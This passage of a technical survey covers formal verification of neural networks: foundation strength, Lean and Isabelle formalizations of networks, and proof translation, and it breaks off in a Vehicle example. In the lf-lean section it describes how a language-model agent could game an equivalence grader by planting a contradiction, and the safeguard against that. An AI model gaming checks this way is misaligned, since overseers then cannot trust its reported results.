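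In Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates code with conditions that must hold before and after each function runs, and the tool turns these into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Dafny is its own language, while Verus works on Rust. When the solver succeeds, the programmer writes little or no proof. But these tools usually have no small kernel to recheck the result, so users have to trust both the solver and the translation into formulas.

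## How strong are the foundations, and can proofs move between them?

Isabelle's kernel cannot check a Lean proof directly because the two systems use different rules. Whether the theorem carries over depends on how their foundations relate, which logicians study through interpretations. An interpretation of foundation A in foundation B translates every statement of A into the language of B. B must prove the translation of each of A's axioms, and its rules must be able to reproduce every inference that A's rules allow.

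If foundation B interprets foundation A, any contradiction in A would yield one in B, so A is consistent whenever B is. The interpretation also gives a step-by-step way to turn any proof in A into a proof in B. Foundations can be ranked by consistency strength, and B is strictly stronger than A in this ranking when B proves that A is consistent.

### The ranking

Higher-order logic (HOL) is the weakest of the main foundations. Andrew Pitts interpreted it in set theory in the early 1990s, for the documentation of the HOL system. Each type is a non-empty set, the truth values form a set with two members, and $\alpha \to \beta$ is the set of all functions from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. All the sets this requires appear early in the hierarchy built by repeatedly taking power sets, starting from the empty set. ZFC proves that these sets exist, so it proves that HOL is consistent.

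Dependent type theory is stronger because of its universes. *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (Werner, 1997) interprets set theory in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions and the calculus in set theory. The calculus is the type theory behind Rocq and, with variations, Lean.

Werner interprets each type as a set and each dependent function type as the set of all suitable functions. A false statement becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set whose single member stands for all its proofs. A universe must become a set large enough to contain every function set formed from its members. Werner obtains such sets by assuming inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that power sets and unions cannot reach from below. ZFC cannot prove that any exist. The type theory with $i$ universes is consistent if ZFC with $i-1$ inaccessible cardinals is.

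In the opposite direction, he adapts an idea of Peter Aczel's and defines an inductive type of sets with one constructor:

$$\mathrm{sup} : \Pi A{:}\mathrm{Type}_i.\ (A \to \mathrm{Set}) \to \mathrm{Set}.$$

The term $\mathrm{sup}\,A\,f$ stands for the set of all $f(a)$ with $a$ in $A$. For a set with two members, $A$ is the type of booleans and $f$ sends "true" to one member and "false" to the other. Two such sets count as equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. Most of the ZFC axioms are then provable, but replacement and choice require adding choice principles to the type theory. With these and excluded middle, $n+2$ universes are enough for ZFC with $n$ inaccessible cardinals, so one more universe is enough for each additional inaccessible cardinal. Werner checked the encoding of ZFC in Coq. He had not yet formally derived the inaccessible cardinals, but he considered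 it reasonable to expect that result.

Mario Carneiro's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), gives Lean's exact consistency strength. As Carneiro restates the result in the talk *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean with its three standard axioms is equiconsistent with ZFC plus, for each natural number $n$, the axiom "there are $n$ inaccessible cardinals". Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many of these axioms are enough to justify it.

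The thesis is about Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a rule that equates a structure with the record of its fields. In his later paper on Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean, Carneiro writes that these changes significantly affect the theory, so the old soundness proof is "no longer directly applicable", although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. While formalizing the old proof, Carneiro also found a gap in its argument that a term has only one type up to definitional equality. He still believes that claim and says there is another way to prove soundness. For the Lean that people use today, consistency relative to these cardinals is well supported but has not yet been fully proved.

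Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, which Mizar uses, goes further than Lean by providing a universe around every set. Writing $<$ for "strictly weaker than", the order is:

$$\text{HOL} \;<\; \text{ZFC} \;<\; \text{Lean} \;<\; \text{Tarski–Grothendieck}.$$

A stronger foundation does not settle every question. In a discussion between Carneiro and Paz (2024), Carneiro points out that the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC can neither prove nor refute, is independent of Lean too. He suspects that removing Lean's three axioms would leave its consistency strength unchanged, but he has no proof.

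Two foundations of equal strength can also prove different theorems. ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent if ZFC is, but a proof in that theory would persuade almost no one. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) use this example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* to motivate a finer comparison. They show that Lean and the matching set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. They describe the set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, but their argument needs Carneiro's version, which has a separate axiom for each $n$ saying that there are at least $n$ of them. A single axiom asserting infinitely many would be stronger, since it would prove Lean consistent, which Lean itself cannot do.

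This theorem covers claims about trained networks. A set of natural numbers can encode a real number, so second-order arithmetic can state that a particular network with rational weights keeps its output below 1 on a whole region of inputs. Anyone who accepts the set theory should therefore accept a Lean proof of such a claim. The reservation about Lean 4 applies here too, because Bresolin and Mamino work from Carneiro's description of the rules.

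### How much strength does a network claim need?

The running example needs almost none of this. Suppose that $f$ exceeds 1 somewhere in the permitted range, and take the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, where $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$. Then

$$x_1 - x_2 > 1, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0.$$

Adding the last two inequalities gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, which contradicts the first. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. The whole argument is linear arithmetic with rational coefficients, and logical systems far weaker than HOL can carry it out.

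A Lean proof of the claim will still use Mathlib's construction of the real numbers, which relies on more of the type theory than the argument requires. The list of axioms that Lean prints doesn't show this, because universes and inductive types are rules of the type theory rather than axioms. The excess is awkward to measure because, as Carneiro says in a discussion with Buzzard (2024), deleting the higher universes breaks basic properties of the type theory. He suggests interpreting these universes as smaller cardinals that ZFC can prove to exist, though these don't support all of Lean's type constructions.

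For larger networks, the difficulty is finding the proof. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) treat verification as a search for a counterexample, which is an input $x$ and an output $y$ such that $N(x) = y$ and $P(x, y)$, where $N$ is the network and $P$ describes unwanted behaviour. If none exists, the network is safe in that respect. Each ReLU unit creates two cases, so a network with $n$ units can have $2^n$ cases in total, each a system of linear inequalities when $P$ is linear. An algorithm can check every case, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

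Some specifications, such as "the output never exceeds $x_1^2 + x_2^2$", multiply variables. Such claims belong to the theory of the real field, whose statements use addition, multiplication, order and quantifiers over the reals. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any such statement is true. However, the running time of general procedures grows so quickly with the number of variables that they are useful only for small problems.

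The sigmoid, another common activation function, introduces the exponential:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1}.$$

Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real field with the exponential function added, and the question is still open. Isac and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify every network built from ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Verifying a network only requires deciding whether certain numbers exist, whereas Tarski's problem allows any pattern of "for all" and "there exists". Alex Wilkie proved that every formula about the reals with the exponential has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", which is why the two problems can be equivalent.

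*Verisig* (2018), which presents a method for checking control systems that contain neural networks, proves that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, mild assumptions about the weights are enough, without the conjecture. Allowing a small error also makes the problem decidable. Isac and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether the output can reach a threshold, to within $\varepsilon$, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

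Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid in the running example gives

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \sigma(x_1 - x_2) + \sigma(x_2 - x_1).$$

A program that computes ever-tighter numerical bounds on the exponential can prove $g \le 1.001$ but never $g \le 1$, because $g$ equals 1 everywhere and any rounding margin pushes the bound above 1. A person can prove $g \le 1$ in one line from the identity $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. Whether one method works for all networks is an open problem, but people can still prove individual claims.

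Changing the foundation does not remove the difficulty. If some sound foundation could prove every true claim about these networks and refute every false one, a program could decide any such claim by listing the foundation's proofs until it reached a proof or a refutation. That program would be the algorithm Tarski asked about. If no such algorithm exists, HOL, ZFC, Lean and Tarski–Grothendieck set theory must each leave some of these claims undecided.

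### Limits on self-checking

Consistency strength matters when the theorem is about a foundation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent foundation cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Lean can prove that ZFC with ten inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but it cannot prove that Lean is. Work on verified checkers such as Candle and Lean4Lean therefore aims to prove that the code follows the foundation's rules. The consistency of those rules must be proved in a stronger theory or assumed.

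Löb's theorem extends the limit from consistency to trust in individual proofs. Let $T$ be a foundation of this kind, and let $\Box\varphi$ abbreviate "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The implication $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ then means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this implication only when it already proves $\varphi$, so a consistent $T$ cannot prove it for every $\varphi$.

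This follows from Gödel's result. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and add $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ produces no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since $\neg\varphi$ contradicts $T$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

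*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to artificial agents that build their own successors. The paper's agent acts only when it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same rule and the same $T$. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof in $T$ before it acts. To conclude that the successor's action will be safe, the agent must infer $\varphi$ from $\Box\varphi$, where $\varphi$ states that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe, so it would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance. It could approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory, but each generation would then have a weaker theory than the one before.

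Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar responded in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), using the proof assistant HOL4. They assume that a large cardinal exists and use it to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. They then show how to ensure that a statement $\varphi$ has the same meaning inside the model as outside. Everything provable in HOL is true in the model, so they can derive $\varphi$ from the statement that $\varphi$ is provable in HOL. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the large cardinal assumption makes the theory they reason in stronger than HOL. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they extend the technique to verifying systems that can replace themselves.

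Both works are about idealized agents that act only on formal proofs. Agents built on language models don't choose actions this way, and their developers can check a successor from outside in whatever foundation they like. Löb's theorem applies to all the main foundations because each contains enough arithmetic, so the obstacle is no reason to prefer one over another.

### Dependent function types as sets

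Werner showed on paper that types can be interpreted as sets. Yang, Guilloud and Kunčak (2026), in *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?*, build part of this correspondence in Lisa, a proof assistant with a small kernel for first-order logic and set theory. They want users to be able to write dependently typed expressions while the kernel handles only sets.

The embedding uses the set-theoretic idea of a function as a set of pairs. A term $\lambda x{:}T.\,u(x)$ becomes

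$$\{\langle x, u(x)\rangle : x \in T\}.$$

The type $\Pi x{:}T.\,L(x)$ becomes the set of all functions on $T$ whose value at each $x$ lies in $L(x)$. In Lisa, the type of `zeros`, $\Pi n{:}\mathbb{N}.\,\mathbb{R}^n$, would be a set of functions on $\mathbb{N}$. `zeros` would be the member of that set containing the pairs $\langle 2, (0,0)\rangle$, $\langle 3, (0,0,0)\rangle$ and so on.

"Term $t$ has type $A$" then means $t \in A$, and the typing rules become theorems. For example, if $f$ is in $\Pi x{:}T.\,L(x)$ and $a$ is in $T$, Lisa can prove that $f$ applied to $a$ is in $L(a)$. An automatic tactic works through an expression and combines such facts into a proof that the kernel can check, so users don't have to trust the tactic.

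Because types are sets in Lisa, vectors of length $m+n$ and $n+m$ need no casts once a user has proved that $m+n = n+m$. The drawback is that a Lisa proof must use a theorem to show that applying $\lambda x.\,u(x)$ to $a$ gives $u(a)$, whereas Lean's kernel evaluates function applications during type checking.

Universes require an axiom beyond ZFC. The universe $\mathrm{Type}_1$ must be a set, since it is a member of $\mathrm{Type}_2$, and it must contain every function type built from its members. The standard axioms don't provide such sets, so Yang and colleagues add Tarski's axiom, which places every set $x$ inside some universe $U$ that is closed under pairs, unions, power sets and replacement. They prove that such a universe is also closed under dependent function types. Applying the axiom repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives the hierarchy. Users have to write universe levels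 explicitly, which Lean and Rocq users rarely do.

Their main example composes a function $f : A \to B$ with an identity function that works for every type, and the tactic automatically proves that the result has type $A \to B$. The embedding doesn't cover inductive types or recursive functions. Much of Mathlib depends on these features, so this is a large gap for anyone hoping to import Lean proofs. Earlier work in Lisa does support both for the simpler types of HOL.

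The embedding supports subtyping only in part. Many programming languages accept a function defined on all real numbers where a function on $[0,1]$ is needed. When functions are sets of pairs, however, ReLU on $\mathbb{R}$ is a different object from ReLU on $[0,1]$ and is not a member of $[0,1] \to \mathbb{R}$. Yang and colleagues therefore let a function's set of results be enlarged but require the domains to match exactly. They call the embedding a first step towards translating statements and proofs from Lean 4 and Rocq.

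### Translating proofs in practice

Translation from HOL is further along. Bresolin and Mamino mention an automatic translator from Isabelle/HOL to Isabelle/ZF that Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp published in 2010. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that simulates HOL Light proofs in Lisa. Bresolin and Mamino's argument implies that statements of second-order arithmetic could be translated automatically from Lean to Isabelle/ZF, but someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF. They leave open whether that would be practical.

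Dedukti is a shared intermediate language that avoids the need for a separate translator between every pair of systems. It is a small dependent type theory in which users describe a foundation by declaring its symbols and adding rewrite rules that the checker applies automatically. Dedukti can then check proofs from that foundation. François Thiré (2018), in *Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants*, used it to export an arithmetic library containing Fermat's little theorem to Coq, Matita and the HOL family. The shared version of the library needed only an extension of simple type theory. A proof can move from a strong foundation to a weaker one if it doesn't use the additional strength, and the example of $f \le 1$ suggests that many network proofs don't.

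Frédéric Blanqui's *Translating HOL-Light Proofs to Coq* (2024) also translates through Dedukti. The translation itself is automatic, but the output includes HOL Light's own definitions of the numbers and the functions on them. A Coq user therefore can't immediately apply an imported theorem about real numbers to the real numbers in Coq's library. To fix this, Blanqui proved by hand that some of the imported types and functions equal their Coq counterparts, and used the Coq versions throughout.

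Bresolin and Mamino give a logical example of the same problem. Inside Lean, one can construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" is true. The model's finite ordinals obey the axioms of set theory, but this statement is true of them and false of Lean's natural numbers. A translator that mapped "natural number" to those ordinals would follow the rules and still change what theorems mean. They therefore insist on the conventional translation, which sends natural numbers to Lean's inductive type `Nat`.

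Language models translate source text, so they can use the target library's own definitions, but they can also pick the wrong ones. If a model declared the inputs of $f$ as natural numbers instead of real numbers, the claim $f \le 1$ would type-check and still be true. But the only natural numbers between 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so the theorem would cover four input pairs instead of infinitely many.

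Viennot, Baudart and colleagues measured this kind of error in *Minif2f in Rocq*. They asked language models to translate 488 theorem statements from a competition mathematics benchmark into Rocq. The models produced 478 translations after feedback from error messages. Experts checked 150 of these and found three errors. At that rate, around ten of the 478 would be wrong. *Lean2Isabelle*, which translates Lean proofs into Isabelle/HOL, splits the task into predicting the target statement and producing an Isabelle theory that proves it. Researchers can therefore test proof writing on statements already known to be correct.

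#### A translation with proofs of equivalence

In January 2026, the company Theorem released *lf-lean*, a translation from Rocq to Lean of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning. Each translated statement comes with a proof that it matches the original. The translation includes definitions and theorem statements, but not the proofs of the theorems.

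For each statement, a program first generates a specification of a correct translation. A language-model agent writes the Lean version, which another tool imports back into Rocq. The agent must then prove in Rocq that the original and the re-imported version are equivalent. A grader checks that proof and looks for unsupported assumptions.

Two data types count as equivalent if there are functions between them, one in each direction, that undo each other. This test is too weak for statements when any two proofs of a statement are equal, because any two true statements, such as $1 = 1$ and $2 = 2$, then count as translations of each other. The theorem therefore also requires the parts of the statements to correspond. If a statement applies a construction to two types, its translation must apply a matching construction to matching types, and the two constructions must agree on all other inputs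 too.

The grader also has to stop an agent from introducing a contradiction to prove equivalences. Suppose the Rocq source assumes that the real numbers exist and satisfy certain axioms. An agent could define the Lean version of the reals as the empty type while keeping those axioms. It could then use the resulting contradiction to prove every equivalence it needed.

Rocq's ordinary universe of statements lacks Lean's proof irrelevance, so the import tool places Lean's statements in SProp, a separate Rocq universe that has it. Theorem adds an axiom that equates the two universes and says the axiom is consistent with software verification projects. The equivalence proofs depend on that axiom and on the import tool.

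Theorem reports that agents completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand and claims a speed-up of more than 350 times on the verification work. That comparison is generous because the 15 hours don't include building the translation system, and the estimate for human work comes from dividing 215,000 lines of machine-written proof by a typical human rate. People might have needed far fewer lines.

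Jason Gross, who led the project, gives a "very big" caveat in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (2026). He explains that the strict equivalence test pushes the models towards Lean code with the same structure as the Rocq original, even where a Lean user would write something more natural. Theorem reports that the models often rewrote standard definitions instead of using Lean's existing ones, which is partly why 6,000 lines of Rocq became about 25,000 lines of Lean. *Software Foundations in Lean*, a separate edition for students maintained at the University of Pennsylvania, includes the same volume.

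## How is a neural network defined in each foundation?

Proving or translating a claim about a network requires first defining the network as a formal object. This was easy for $f$ because its input is a pair of numbers. Networks for images or text work on arrays with several axes, such as height, width and colour. Machine-learning programmers call such an array a tensor and the list of its axis lengths its shape, so a matrix with two rows and three columns is a tensor of shape [2, 3]. A layer is defined only for inputs of the right shape, and George and colleagues cite a study that ranks shape errors among the most common bugs in deep-learning programs. A formalization can include the shape in the tensor's type, or leave it out and require a separate proof that the sizes match.

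### Shapes in the type

TorchLean puts the shape into the type. Its definition of a tensor amounts to two equations:

$$\mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(\mathrm{scalar}) = \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(\mathrm{dim}(n, s)) = \mathrm{Fin}\,n \to \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the type of the entries, for example the real numbers. A tensor with no axes is a single entry. A tensor whose outermost axis has length $n$ is a function that takes a position below $n$ and returns a smaller tensor. A 2 × 3 matrix of reals therefore takes a row number and returns a function from column numbers to reals.

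Representing a tensor as a function is convenient in proofs because two tensors are equal if their entries agree, and there is no need to reason about the order in which a computer stores the entries. It is less convenient for running programs because each training step wraps another function around the previous weights. TorchLean can rebuild such a tensor as an array with the same entries.

A layer is a function from tensors of one shape to tensors of another, and two layers compose only if the shapes in between agree. In the notation of LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current documentation, the architecture of the running example is:

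```
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 2,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 2 1
  ]
```

The weights are separate. TorchLean keeps them in a list whose entries may have different types, one tensor for each parameter shape. To obtain $f$, the user supplies

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = 0.$$

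The output is a vector of length 1, so the claim $f \le 1$ becomes a claim about that vector's only entry.

If the last layer were `nn.linear 3 1`, Lean would reject the definition, because the layer before it produces two numbers. Lean would also report a type error for a weight matrix with a missing row or a bias of length 3. An accidental broadcast is a type error too, because TorchLean makes broadcasting an explicit operation with its own type. Python frameworks often stretch a tensor silently to fit another, so subtracting four targets of shape [4] from four predictions of shape [4, 1] gives a 4 × 4 table instead of four differences.

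Many mistakes don't change the shape, such as a wrong sign in $W_1$ or the transposition of a square weight matrix. Swapping height and width is a type error for a 28 × 30 image but not for a 28 × 28 one. Padding the edge of an image with zeros gives the same shape as padding it with copies of the nearest pixel. Shape types would therefore catch only some of the export errors that George and colleagues list.

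### Sizes that do not compute

When every size is a specific number, the kernel can usually do the arithmetic. A 28 × 28 image flattens to a vector of length $28 \cdot 28$, and a layer that expects 784 inputs accepts it. When sizes contain variables, the user needs casts again. For example, joining three vectors can give length $(m + n) + k$ or $m + (n + k)$, depending on which pair the user joined first.

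Ordinary architectures run into this. A one-dimensional convolution slides a short filter along its input. If the input has length $n$, the filter has length 3 and the layer adds one zero at each end, the output has length

$$n + 2 - 3 + 1.$$

A residual connection adds this output to the original input, so both need length $n$. They have that length in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the expression for the output's length equals 1 when $n$ is 0. For a variable $n$, the kernel reduces the expression to $(n - 1) + 1$ and can't reduce it further. The user has to assume that $n$ is at least 1, prove that the lengths are equal, and insert a cast. If the library defined the length as $n + 2 + 1 - 3$, the kernel would reduce it to $n$ and no cast would be needed.

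A library can hide some of this by having its reshape operation take an extra argument, a proof that the old and new shapes have the same number of entries. The user then applies reshape without seeing a cast, but anyone proving that flattening and unflattening a tensor returns the original still has to deal with that proof. These difficulties arise mostly in theorems about networks of every size, since a claim about one trained network has fixed sizes throughout.

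### One graph, several number systems

TorchLean can compile a model to a computation graph, a list of operations in which every intermediate value has one definition and depends only on earlier ones. For $f$ the graph is

$$u = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u), \qquad y = W_2 v + b_2.$$

Each operation carries a tag such as "linear" or "relu", and each tag has a fixed meaning for every supported type of entry. Interpreting every operation in a graph $G$ over the real numbers gives the function $[\![G]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}$. The same graph can also be interpreted over floating-point numbers for execution and over intervals for computing bounds.

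At $x = (0.25, 0.75)$, the real reading gives $u = (-0.5, 0.5)$, $v = (0, 0.5)$ and $y = 0.5$. The interval reading can start from the range $[0, 1]$ for each input, which gives $[-1, 1]$ for both entries of $u$, $[0, 1]$ for both entries of $v$ and $[0, 2]$ for $y$. The range for $y$ is correct but too wide to prove $f \le 1$.

The graph also supports training. Backpropagation computes how the output changes with each input or weight by working backwards through the operations. George and colleagues prove that for every well-typed graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules,

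$$\mathrm{backprop}(G, x, \bar y) = \left(D[\![G]\!](x)\right)^{*} \bar y,$$

where $D$ is the derivative, the star is the adjoint (for a matrix of real numbers, the transpose) and $\bar y$ says how much weight to give each output. For $f$ at $(0.75, 0.25)$ with $\bar y = 1$, the result is $(1, -1)$: raising $x_1$ raises the output and raising $x_2$ lowers it. Where $x_1 = x_2$, both ReLU units are at their kink and have no derivative, so the theorem needs side conditions there.

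The proof combines one lemma per operation, so nobody has to repeat it for each architecture. LeanDojo reports that TorchLean's operators with a fixed number of inputs take 166 value inputs in total, and that Lean has checked a derivative certificate for each corresponding gradient. Both the proof and the certificates are about exact real arithmetic.

A single graph removes the need to export the model to a verifier with its own definition of a convolution, but some gaps remain. George and colleagues treat GPU code as an external component that must agree with the graph's meaning, and they record this agreement as an assumption where they have tested it but not proved it. LeanDojo also provides a tool that captures a graph from a PyTorch or JAX program. The tool checks the graph's structure and types, but according to its documentation, these checks don't prove that the graph matches the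 Python program. The export problem therefore remains for models already trained in Python.

### Networks in higher-order logic

Types in higher-order logic cannot depend on numbers, so Isabelle/HOL users need another way to keep track of sizes. Brucker and Stell (2026) tried several in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, which covers feed-forward networks and has two main models of them.

One definition represents a network as a directed graph of individual neurons, much like a textbook drawing. Neurons are vertices with numerical identifiers, and edges carry weights. The graph has no loops, and each edge leads from a lower identifier to a higher one. Brucker and Stell call this ordering unnecessary in principle but helpful for proving that computations terminate. To compute a prediction, a function starts at an output edge and works back to the inputs. At each neuron, it forms the set of incoming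 values, each tagged with its source neuron. Because a set contains each element only once, two untagged values of 0.5 from different neurons would contribute 0.5 instead of 1.

The other model is a list of layers, as in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Each layer is an input, output, dense or activation layer, and a dense layer applies the linear step followed by a nonlinear function. One version stores weights as lists of lists, so $W_1$ is `[[1, -1], [-1, 1]]`. Its type is "list of lists of reals", which also includes `[[1, -1, 5], [2]]`.

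Since the type allows malformed matrices, a separate predicate describes the well-formed ones. A dense layer with $u$ units and $k$ inputs is consistent if $u$ and $k$ are positive, its bias has length $u$, its weight list has $u$ rows of length $k$, and its activation function appears in the network's table of functions. A network is consistent if each layer passes this test with $k$ equal to the number of units in the previous layer.

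Isabelle accepts the definition of a network that fails the test, but the prediction function then returns `None`, meaning "no result", instead of a vector. If the bound on $f$ is stated as "if the prediction is $y$, then $y \le 1$", it is true of every network that never returns a prediction, whatever its weights. Brucker and Stell prove that a consistent network returns a prediction exactly when the input has the right length, so users can rule out this kind of vacuous theorem by proving that their network is consistent.

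They also define a faster prediction function that skips the checks. It pairs inputs with weights using a standard list operation that stops at the end of the shorter list, so it ignores any surplus weights. They prove that the fast function and the checked one agree for consistent networks and inputs of the right length.

Another version of the layer model uses a matrix library in which the number of rows and columns is an ordinary value attached to each matrix, so it needs the same kind of consistency test. Brucker and Stell recommend lists for verifying a particular network, because lists are easier to execute, and matrices for proving facts about networks in general. To prove the two versions equivalent, they convert networks between them, show that the conversion preserves consistency, and then show that the predictions agree. The conversion has to transpose the weights, because each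 neuron's weights form a row in the list version and a column in the matrix version. They also prove that the graph model and the layer model agree on the networks that both can represent.

#### Dimensions as types

For one part of the work, Brucker and Stell switch to Harrison's encoding of dimensions as types. Their matrix type `fixed_mat` takes a type of entries and two finite types, whose sizes give the numbers of rows and columns. Isabelle lets users write numerals as types, so $W_1$ can have the type `(real, 2, 2) fixed_mat`, and adding it to a 3 × 3 matrix is a type error.

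They use it to study Lipschitz continuity. A function is $C$-Lipschitz if its outputs are never more than $C$ times as far apart as its inputs. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and $f$ is $\sqrt{2}$-Lipschitz for ordinary Euclidean distance. Such constants limit how much a small disturbance of the input can change a prediction. Isabelle's theorems about distance apply to any type in the class of normed vector spaces. The type of 2 × 2 matrices can belong to this class, but the type of matrices of all sizes cannot in the ordinary way, because it has no single zero matrix and no sensible sum of a 2 × 2 and a 3 × 3 matrix.

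The drawback is having to build a second matrix library. Brucker and Stell had to redefine addition, scaling, multiplication and the norm for `fixed_mat` and prove the laws that the class requires. Their material on Lipschitz continuity, including this groundwork, fills more than 50 of roughly 200 pages.

Encoding sizes as types causes a worse problem for whole networks, because all members of an Isabelle list must have the same type. A layer that maps 2 numbers to 8 would have a different type from one that maps 8 numbers to 1, so a list containing both is a type error. Higher-order logic has no general type for networks of any depth whose neighbouring widths agree. Dependent type theory can define one, in which a network from $m$ to $n$ numbers is either empty, when $m$ and $n$ are equal, or a layer from $m$ to some $k$ followed by a network from $k$ to $n$. The usual solution in higher-order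 logic is to represent sizes as values instead of types, as Brucker and Stell's layer model does.

Isabelle's lack of dependent types makes little difference to a theorem about one trained network, because Isabelle can run the consistency test once, as a finite calculation. It matters more for a theorem about all networks, where the user has to assume that the network passes the test and carry that assumption through each induction over the layers. Lean users may have to carry casts through these inductions instead.

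#### Importing a trained network

Brucker and Stell also wrote an import tool for TensorFlow.js, a version of TensorFlow for web browsers. TensorFlow.js saves a network's structure as a text file and its weights and biases in a separate binary file. The tool reads both files and produces Isabelle definitions in whichever model the user chooses.

Several of the properties they define compare the imported network with expected results on a list of test inputs. One requires every output to lie within a given tolerance of the recorded one. Another requires the largest output to be in the same position, which is enough for a classifier. These properties cover finitely many inputs, so they are closer to tests than to the bound on $f$, but they can reveal a faulty import. Other lemmas help the user prove something about every input that differs from a given input in at most one, two or three positions,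 by considering each choice of changed positions separately. Brucker and Stell present their case studies, a small compass network and a network that classifies lines on a grid, as demonstrations.

### Networks as sets

In set theory, a matrix of shape [2, 3] is a function from the set $\{0, 1\} \times \{0, 1, 2\}$ to $\mathbb{R}$, and a layer is a function from $\mathbb{R}^m$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$. A network can be a finite sequence of layers. Since every layer is a set, a sequence can contain layers of different widths, which avoids the obstacle in higher-order logic. Flattening a matrix still requires an explicit function, because a matrix assigns numbers to pairs of positions and a vector assigns them to single positions.

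Composing layers requires a proof that each layer's output lies in the next layer's domain, but the user can write the definition without giving that proof. If the widths don't match, the result in Isabelle/ZF is the empty set, which a reader could mistake for the number zero. Brucker and Stell's function returns `None` instead, which is safer, and a set-theoretic library could do the same.

ZFC is expressive enough to define neural networks. It interprets higher-order logic, so every definition in Brucker and Stell's formalization has a counterpart in ZFC. A team that wanted to verify networks in set theory would need a good matrix library, automation for real inequalities and an import tool.

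### Real numbers without excluded middle

The paper proof of $f \le 1$ considered the cases $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 \le x_1$. In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" has to show which of the two holds, and for real numbers this can be impossible. A constructive real number is, roughly, a procedure that computes rational approximations to any requested accuracy. If every approximation to $x$ so far has been 0, with an error of at most one millionth, then $x$ could still be slightly positive, slightly negative or exactly zero. A program that reports "$x \le 0$" or "$x \ge 0$" must choose after finitely many approximations, and the next one could show that the choice was wrong. Constructive logic therefore does not prove that every real number is at most zero or at least zero.

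ReLU itself is unaffected, because one can approximate $\max(0, x)$ by applying the maximum to the approximations of $x$. The bound on $f$ survives as well. Let $a = x_1 - x_2$. Addition distributes over the maximum, so

$$\max(0, a) + \max(0, -a) = \max(0, a, -a).$$

The maximum of a set of numbers is at most 1 if each number is at most 1, and $-1 \le a \le 1$ because both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This proof does not require deciding which input is larger.

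A similar workaround applies to any bound of the form "at most". Constructively, $y \le 1$ means that $y > 1$ is impossible, so one proves it by assuming $y > 1$ and deriving a contradiction. Constructive logic permits a case split when the goal is a contradiction, so even a long proof can split on the sign of every ReLU input.

To prove a strict inequality constructively, such as that one class's score $s$ is higher than another's score $t$, the user must give a positive gap between them, so refuting $s \le t$ isn't enough. The user can instead prove $s \ge t + 0.01$, which is not strict and can be proved by refuting its opposite. A function that returns the winning class for any vector of real scores is harder to define, because it would have to decide which score is larger even when they are arbitrarily close.

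The issue does not arise in most of these systems. Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, HOL Light and ZFC are classical, and so is Lean's Mathlib. Rocq is constructive by default, but its standard library of real numbers assumes axioms that allow the case split. The issue affects Agda users who add no classical axioms, and Rocq users who choose a constructive library of reals, typically because they want to compute with the numbers. Rational numbers cause no trouble in any of these systems, since a program can always compare two fractions.

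### Keeping the network outside the proof assistant

Vehicle is a specification language for neural networks that sits between proof assistants and specialised verifiers. The claim about $f$ would look like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x .
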